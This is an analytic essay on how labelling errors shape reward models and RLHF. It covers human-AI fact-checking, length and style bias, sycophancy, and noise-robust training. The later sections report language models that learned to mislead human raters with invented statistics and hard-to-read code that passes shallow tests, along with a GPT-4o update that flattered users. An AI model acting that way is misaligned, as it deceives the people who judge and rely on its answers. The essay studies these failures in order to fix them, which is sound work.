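Two checks are most useful when they fail on different claims. Suppose a model misjudges 12 claims in 100 and a rater working alone misjudges 25. If their mistakes are independent, the rater will correctly judge nine of the 12 claims the model got wrong, and a developer can find those nine by comparing the two sets of verdicts.

Now suppose the rater sees the model's verdict first and accepts it half the time without checking. The rater's error rate falls from 25% to 18.5%, but the rater now catches only four or five of the model's 12 mistakes, because copied verdicts contain the same errors. The model alone would have been wrong only 12% of the time, so the developer would have had more accurate labels without paying a rater.

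Raters who check facts with AI assistance may rely on it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that if a model has "spoon-fed" the rater a persuasive explanation, the rater might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how to avoid this. They also work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in cheaper checks on its Gemini models. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and had careful human raters establish whether each was accurate. They compared an AI checker with people from Prolific, whom they had not selected for fact-checking skill.

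The AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence, then took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people, who averaged less than two and a half minutes per sentence, were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among them was right on 80.6%.

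The AI's confidence, measured by how many of its runs agreed, was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where 62% or fewer of the runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave about the best result on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

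### Which kind of help worked

The researchers next gave separate groups of about 70 raters different parts of the AI checker's output. The results below compare each group with raters who had no help, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
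| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with quotations raised average accuracy significantly, to 73.3%, about four points higher than for raters without help. When the AI was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without any, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater can read it and draw a different one.

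Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts did best of all when the AI was right, at 86%, but they did so much worse when it was wrong that their overall improvement was not significant. Raters over-relied on the assistant even though Jain and colleagues had warned them in several places that it could mislead them, and had labelled its verdict as a prediction that might be incorrect.

In the ibuprofen case, a rater would see the Food and Drug Administration's sentence about waiting half an hour, with no green tick beside it, and would have to decide whether it covers coated aspirin. If there were a tick, many raters would probably move on without considering this.

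When the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations, and took a majority vote, accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences rose to 84.5%. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Practice may account for part of the rise from 89.3%, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again, while the unassisted ratings came from the first round.

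The last round of experiments suggests that practice is important. By then, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Raters in this round averaged over four and a half minutes per sentence, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more time. A developer that adopts an assistant because it helps new raters should therefore test it again once those raters have experience.

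Sending people only the uncertain cases also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. No person would have seen those, and they make up roughly three-quarters of the mistakes that remained in the best combined result. Finding them would require a random audit of the confident verdicts as well.

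### The case for keeping people

An AI checker may miss the same errors as the model it checks. Findeis and colleagues asked AI judges to choose between a working solution to a hard programming problem and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Without tools, judges built on OpenAI's models picked the working code only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Models may favour text that resembles their own, although the judges may also have reacted to other differences in style. Letting the judges run the code raised the figure to just over 70%, because a test result doesn't depend on the code's style.

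The closest equivalent to running code when checking facts is a web search, and web pages can be wrong. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on the language model to assess the pages it finds, with no further check. It could accept the outdated guideline on daily aspirin, or the misleading slide about ampoules on the California pharmacy board's site. Running the checker 50 times wouldn't help if every run found the same faulty page, because the AI would then be confident in a wrong answer. A pharmacist who knows that the advice has changed has a reason to doubt the page.

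Specialist labels can also depend on knowing how a profession applies its rules. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models the guidelines that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had used, and asked them to label 1,000 items from five datasets. With a plain prompt, four leading models of the time matched the experts on 64% to 69% of items on average. All four scored above 83% on one legal dataset but no higher than 47% on the other. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered every model's average.

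Discussion between three models improved the labels, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when the other two were right. Later models have replaced all three, and the checkers in this study couldn't search the web. Tseng and colleagues also didn't have new experts relabel the items, so nobody knows how closely a second specialist would have matched the first.

Some judgements, such as which of two research plans is more promising, can't be settled by looking up a source. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on judgements of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers in the field scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two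 points out of five.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so in 77%, based on drawing a score for each proposal at random from researchers outside the original discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. All three authors did the work at Anthropic or through its fellowship programme, and the result is unfavourable to the company's models.

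Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so the test can barely distinguish Fable 5 from a guesser and is even less able to rank the models. Still, the scores suggest that progress on other tasks hadn't carried over to this one by August 2026.

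The gap may also depend on how the test works. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A reader who commented on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might both judge better with more time. For a larger test of whether models can spot unsound methods, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,099 real research proposals and collected experts' judgements on 327 of them.

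The researchers who produced TASTE's labels agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions, and 68% after discussing their judgements and keeping only those they felt strongly about. Some disagreements came from differences over whether a method would work, and others from misreading a proposal. The final labels record the researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones succeed. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

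## How labelling errors change what a reward model learns

Both people and AI models make labelling mistakes, and training adjusts a reward model's scores to fit all the labels, including the incorrect ones. The harm depends mainly on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

### Random errors shrink the score gap

Suppose 80% of careful raters would choose the correct answer about ibuprofen over the polished one, but some labels come out reversed because people click the wrong button. If p is the share who mean to choose the correct answer and e is the share of labels that are reversed, the share of labels in its favour is:

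(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p at 0.8 and e at 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.68. The best-fitting gap between the two scores under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from ln(80/20), about 1.39, to ln(68/32), about 0.75. The correct answer still scores higher, as it does whenever fewer than half the labels are reversed. Guessing does less damage than reversing because guessers are right half the time, so 40% of raters would have to guess to do as much harm as reversing 20% of the labels.

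Collecting more labels fixes most of this. A developer needs roughly three to four times as many noisy labels as accurate ones to be equally confident that the correct answer is ahead. But no number of these noisy labels will bring the gap back to 1.39, because only 68% of them favour the correct answer.

The errors also shrink large gaps more than small ones. If 99% of raters would reject a dangerous falsehood, the gap without errors is about 4.6, more than three times the gap for the 80% preference. With 20% of labels reversed, it falls to 1.35, less than twice the gap for the 80% preference with the same errors. The reward model then scores a mistake that almost everyone would reject as only somewhat worse than one that a fifth of people would accept.

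Real error rates are uncertain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite a usual range of 20% to 40% for preference datasets, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates from very little to nearly 50%. Some of this "noise" is probably honest disagreement, which more careful labelling would not remove.

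### Experiments with reversed labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. For a small model (86 million parameters), the average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed. For a larger one (2 billion), it halved at about 33%. The formula above gives 22% as the halving point for a pair on which 80% of raters agree, which is between the two measured values.

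Reward models are usually tested for accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose in pairs kept out of training. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but changed the model's choice on 11% of the test pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out, since about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of the changes would probably occur between any two training runs, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the rest.

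Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than choosing at random, as scored by the model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who saw only those scores would have thought the selection was working. The original labels are also an imperfect standard, because 50 people whom Wu recruited through Prolific agreed with them only 56% of the time.

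The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the large-gap pairs changed 23% of the small model's choices, while reversing the small-gap pairs changed 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that real disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, so experiments with evenly spread errors may understate the harm. But Wu reversed every small-gap pair, whereas real raters would label many of them correctly.

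Reward models can still learn when many of their training labels are arbitrary. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%. When every label was arbitrary, accuracy was 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### When most raters make the same mistake

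Systematic error behaves differently. Suppose the false answer about ibuprofen is the more assertive one. A share c of raters check the facts and always choose the true answer. The rest skim, and choose the true answer only 30% of the time. The true answer's share of the labels is:

c + 0.3(1 − c)

The true answer gets more than half of the labels only if more than about 29% of raters check (0.2/0.7). If 20% check, it gets 44% of the labels, and the best-fitting reward model scores the false answer higher by ln(56/44), or about 0.24.

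When labels from a mix of raters point to the wrong preference, collecting more labels from the same mix makes the error worse, as it does with majority voting, because the reward model fits the wrong preference more precisely.

The threshold depends on how often the skimmers choose the false answer. If they chose the true answer only 10% of the time, 44% of raters would have to check. If they split evenly, even a few checkers would put the true answer ahead, given enough labels. The original threshold would also rise, from 29% to 33%, if the checkers were right 90% of the time instead of always.

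A developer can therefore hire more checkers or reduce the differences in style that mislead the skimmers. If the two ibuprofen answers were rewritten in the same tone and at the same length, the skimmers would split more evenly between them, and a small number of checkers could decide the result.

### Why length and confidence stand in for quality

A reward model has to score answers to questions outside its labelled data, so it can't rely on memorising a verdict for each pair. Training strengthens its reliance on whatever features of the text help to predict raters' choices. The two answers in a pair almost always differ in length, and often in layout or tone. Very few pairs depend on how ibuprofen affects blood platelets, and a reward model can use that fact only if it has learned some pharmacology. It can easily fit many labels at once by scoring longer answers slightly higher.

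Human labels can teach a reward model to favour longer answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 Arena votes and found that the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a reward model comes to rely on features such as length and formatting. Raters may favour a feature directly, for instance because bold headings look professional. Or the feature may often accompany something that raters have good reason to value. Longer answers tend to cover more of the question, so the model learns to reward completeness partly by rewarding length, even when an answer is long only because it repeats itself. In the simplified models that Moya and colleagues analyse, both effects come from the mix of training pairs, so collecting more pairs from the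 same source does not remove them.

To measure the result, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and rewrote them to exaggerate it, keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models and three general language models then chose between the versions, and three people judged each pair.

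Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39% of the time. For the reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The vagueness result is the most relevant to fact-checking, because vague answers contain little that a rater can check and are seldom clearly false.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. In their training data, when only one answer in a pair had a list, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. The two figures come from different kinds of pair, so exaggeration by the models may not explain the whole difference. People also liked the lists in the rewritten answers, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. A learned preference for lists therefore partly reflects what people want.

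Random labelling errors can strengthen a reward model's bias towards long answers, even though the errors themselves don't favour length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed. A likely reason is that length is simple enough to learn from noisy labels, which obscure subtler signs of quality.

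Reward models can also learn to favour the writing of particular AI models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even leading reward models give higher scores to familiar phrasing, and warns that a language model may receive extra reward for writing like models from the reward model's own family.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A small bias in the labels can become a large bias in a language model trained on the reward. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. Suppose also that the language model was equally likely to write either answer before training, and that β, the weight of the penalty for changing its behaviour, is 0.1. Training to the exact optimum then makes it write the longer answer about 98% of the time.

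Zhang and colleagues showed that a few labels can start this process. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, then added pairs whose answers differed only in that the preferred one had this formatting.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
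| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88% |

These pairs had an unusually strong effect because only the formatting could explain the label. In ordinary data, a preferred answer with a list usually differs in other ways too, which weakens the link between formatting and the label. When the researchers used the resulting reward models to train a language model, it wrote more bold text and lists than before, even with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

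Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a bias that affects accuracy more directly: sycophancy, meaning here agreement with a user's false belief. When raters choose between an answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it, the log odds that they choose agreement can be averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the reward model favours agreement whenever this average is above zero.

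The average gives great weight to strong preferences, so one error that raters almost unanimously reject can outweigh many cases of mild flattery. Suppose raters lean 60 to 40 towards agreement in nine pairs but choose the correction 99 to 1 in the tenth. In log-odds, the first nine pairs add up to 3.6 and the tenth counts for −4.6, so the average is slightly below zero and the correction scores higher.

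Random labelling errors can undo that protection. If 20% of the labels are reversed, the nine pairs add up to 2.2 but the tenth contributes only −1.35, so the average becomes positive and favours agreement. This happens even though the preferred response in each pair stays the same, because the errors weaken the strongest preference most.

Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested something false, and had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement as the number of answers grew, while on the rest it produced less. Training against a reward can therefore strengthen either corrections or flattery,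 depending on which scores higher.

The researchers suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also labels the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. This would apply to votes on Arena and to the comparisons that chatbots show their users, but the researchers haven't tested it.

### A small clean set against a large noisy one

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 290,000 carefully chosen pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture. It beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. That comparison involves different models as well as different data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. In a more direct test, adding 12 million pairs without the team's checks brought no improvement.

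A more detailed label can also improve a model more than a plain one. CH-Wang and colleagues asked raters to mark the passages they disliked, had a language model rewrite those passages, and then trained a model on pairs of original and improved answers. People preferred this model to one trained on the same number of ordinary choices between answers (277 pairs), by a margin equivalent to winning about 71% of comparisons. Marking the passages took raters little extra time. The experiment used one small model and 263 human comparisons, so the margin is imprecise, and the raters judged general quality, not accuracy.

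Large, rough datasets can still be useful. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. As the data grew, the larger models kept improving on tests with objective answers, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all.

The difference may be because many Stack Exchange voters know the subject or have tried the solution themselves. Their votes would be noisy but right more often than not, and a large enough model could average out the noise. The extra Skywork pairs came from a wide range of public datasets, many of which used AI models as judges, so their labels may have repeated the same mistakes more often. Neither study measured how often its labels were wrong, so this explanation is a guess.

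### Filtering and weighting the labels

A developer can drop suspect labels or the raters who seem to produce them. Cai and Li tested dropping raters by simulating 400 users of varying attentiveness, who each labelled 50 pairs. Keeping only the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the data. Stricter filtering helped when many users were careless, but otherwise discarded too much good data.

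The method relies on attentive users favouring the stronger of two models. When both answers came from the same model, the method couldn't identify careless users and brought no gain, although removing them would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%. The experiment covers only random error, because it used a reward model to simulate attentive users and random choices to simulate careless ones.

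Filtering can make systematic error worse. If a developer drops every label that disagrees with the majority, the 44% of labels in favour of the true ibuprofen answer disappear, and the reward model learns only from labels that favour the false one. Giving more weight to raters who agree with their colleagues has a similar but milder effect. Weighting helps with systematic error only if the developer measures raters' reliability against independently checked answers.

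Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal many mistakes either. Wu had the 50 Prolific participants compare answers and then explain some of their choices, but sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of these swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. Their original choices may have been good, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a label is right.

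### Changing how the model learns from labels

Label smoothing trains a reward model as if every label had a small chance, ε, of being wrong. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) explains that the training target for the preferred answer becomes a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. If ε is 0.1, the gap between the two answers' reward scores is at most ln(90/10), about 2.2, even when every labeller prefers the same answer. This prevents the model from becoming overconfident about a pair that only one person has labelled.

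Label smoothing has the same mathematical effect on the labels as flipping a share ε of them, so it adds to the effect of random errors instead of reversing it. If errors have already cut the correct answer's share from 80% to 68%, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the target to 64% and shrinks the reward gap again, from 0.75 to 0.59.

Noise-tolerant losses try to undo the errors instead. Wang and colleagues' version is equivalent to applying the formula for reversed labels during training. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a probability of q, the penalty is, apart from a constant:

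−ln(e + (1 − 2e)q)

When the labels split 68 to 32 and e is 0.2, the best fit is q = 0.8, the preference before the errors. The ordinary penalty for a single label has no limit, but here it can't exceed −ln(0.2), about 1.6, so one badly mistaken label can't change the scores very much.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on HH-RLHF with extra labels reversed. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred each method's answer to one from the same 3-billion-parameter model before preference training. In the first three rows, a reward model picked the best of 20 answers.

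| Method | No extra errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary loss | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, label smoothing | 80.7% | 76.1% | 70.1% |
| Reward model, noise-tolerant loss | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| DPO, ordinary loss | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| DPO, noise-tolerant loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

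Smoothing made little difference, while the noise-tolerant loss helped most with DPO, which trains on the labels directly. With a smaller language model and 40% of the labels reversed, the ordinary reward model's choices beat the language model's default answers only 43.9% of the time. The noise-tolerant loss raised this to 58.2%. GPT-5 judged overall quality and may have its own stylistic preferences, so these gains don't show that the answers became more accurate.

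The developer also has to estimate e. Wang and colleagues argue that overestimating it is safe, but they assume that one answer in every pair is truly better and that any disagreement is a mistake. If opinion is truly split 80 to 20 and the developer sets e at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the model learns a 95% preference, which erases most of a real difference of opinion.

It is reasonable to assume that a question of fact has one right answer, but the method also assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong. The formula increases the share of whichever answer has the majority, so if 56% of the labels favour the false ibuprofen answer, correcting for 20% random error raises its share to 60%.

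### Teaching the model to ignore style

Correcting systematic errors requires new information about what raters got wrong. Moya and colleagues suggest adding ties, which are pairs with the same content but different styles, and picking the winner of each at random. Neither style is then favoured in these pairs, so they don't teach the model to prefer one. Choosing the ties where the model currently shows the strongest preference achieves similar results with fewer ties.

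Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer is marked as the worse one. This modestly reduced how often reward models disagreed with people, from 39.4% to 32.5% of the test pairs, and their RewardBench scores stayed about the same.

Removing one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a correction for length can push training towards sycophancy or a confident tone, because those features also help predict raters' choices. It also cites earlier work in which reducing the influence of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

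Ties and counterexamples can stop the reward model from scoring the polished answer higher for its polish, but they don't give it a basis for scoring the true answer higher, because they contain no information about whether ibuprofen interferes with aspirin. A developer could supply that information with pairs of answers that match in length, layout and tone and differ in a single claim. Someone would first have to establish which version of the claim is true.

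## Whether better labels make models more truthful

Paying someone to establish which claim is true makes sense only if the finished model improves. The usual argument that it will improve has three steps:

1. Raters reward convincing errors because they don't notice them.
2. Training on those ratings makes convincing errors more common.
3. More accurate labels would reverse this and make the model more truthful.

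The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive answers, which supports the first step but doesn't show that training makes such errors more common. After training on ordinary preference labels, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also cites work in which training on human or AI preferences reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

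### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the second step on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The model answered questions about long passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and write an argument for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled the correct answers, so the researchers could compare those answers with what raters believed.

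They first trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, to imitate human answers and arguments. They then ran reinforcement learning with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on about 8,500 arguments of this kind and the other on about 39,000 votes on Arena.

Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers the model gave before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of it at a normal pace. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

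A third experiment used programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
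| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. In the first experiment, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

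Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the first experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Raters didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after.

Before reinforcement learning, the model often undermined its own case, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards it stuck to one answer and backed it with invented statistics or with quotations that looked relevant. Its programs also became harder to read, so students relied more on running tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

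### The missing passages

The model in the reading experiments had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that Wen and colleagues' code cut the passages to under 500 tokens during training. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the text needed to answer the question.

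The reward models scored each argument from only the question and the two options, without the passage, so they couldn't reward an answer for being correct. Making the argument sound better was almost the only way to get a higher reward. This may be why the two reward models, which came from very different human judgements, raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by nearly the same amount (24.1 and 23.5 points). When Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena-vote experiment with the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

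They then corrected that experiment. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Because the corrected run changed several things at once, they also ran a control that used the new model and prompting but left out the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the gain in the corrected run depended on the passages. But the original problem, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not appear in the control, so the newer model or its prompting must have removed it. The post says in one place that the missing text was entirely responsible for the problem, which the control contradicts.

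Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people would accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal training.

According to the post, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters don't see everything either. This is partly fair, because three minutes is too short to read the passage. But their paper doesn't mention the cuts, and a rater who can search the passage can verify quotations, which the reward model couldn't do.

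The programming result is more reliable, though the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions here too. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Instead of using human labels, this experiment rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their students typically wrote two or three simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students', almost as high as the correlation among the students themselves (0.63). The model trained with this rule learned to pass shallow checks, including some that were not used in training.

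In the corrected reading experiment, the reward model was trained on general human preferences rather than factuality labels, yet accuracy rose by 23 points once the model could compare the argument with the passage. Giving a reward model access to the evidence may matter as much as improving the labels used to train it.

### Rewarding only the right answer

Wen and colleagues report the closest thing to a direct test of accurate labels in an appendix to their paper. They trained the models again, this time rewarding an answer only if it matched the answer key and a program only if it passed every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 problems.

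Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers fooled people far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". On the programming problems, raters became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

This comes close to isolating the effect of label quality, because the starting model, the problems and the training method were the same. But the new reward for the reading questions was more accurate than the old one and also ignored the argument, counting only the model's final choice, so the model gained nothing by writing persuasively. An accurate label for a whole answer about ibuprofen would also have to cover the explanation, because the patient reads it.

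If the reading run used the same shortened passages, some of the gain in correctness must also have come from clues in the questions and options. The reward was available only because others had already worked out the answers. Wen and colleagues say that judgements of this quality, which usually come from experts with no time limit, are too expensive for large-scale training.

### Tuning a model to win votes

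Companies have also tuned real products to please voters. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417. The score came from an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement, which Willison quotes. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it was optimised for conversation and was not the model people could download. The standard version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

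Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

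A gap of 30 places shows how much a developer can gain by optimising for votes, although neighbouring models often had nearly the same score. The ranking measured only votes, so the gap is not evidence that the experimental version was less accurate. The two versions may also have differed in more than their labels.

A developer can also optimise for votes without training on them, by testing many versions and releasing the most popular. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. Arena published a score only for the version a company released, so the company could keep its other scores private.

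Part of the benefit of testing many versions and choosing the best is luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

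Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena disputed much of it. Arena said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped and that any developer could test several versions. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the simulated models varied. The paper also describes this simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, equivalent to a 51.6% win rate against an otherwise equal opponent. It says the advantage fades as new votes arrive, and it promised to mark scores as "provisional" when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

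New votes remove the luck but not the effect of choosing the version that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if voters prefer a model for good reasons, but if they prefer it because it sounds confident, the developer has selected for confidence. Willison complained that Arena's first reply didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

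Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from Arena. They kept the total amount of training fixed and raised Arena's share of the data from 0% to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge. The experiment changed both the prompts and the answers, so it can't isolate the effect of the labels. It also didn't measure truthfulness.

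### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

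Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh these vague doubts against its positive results. It decided to launch the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

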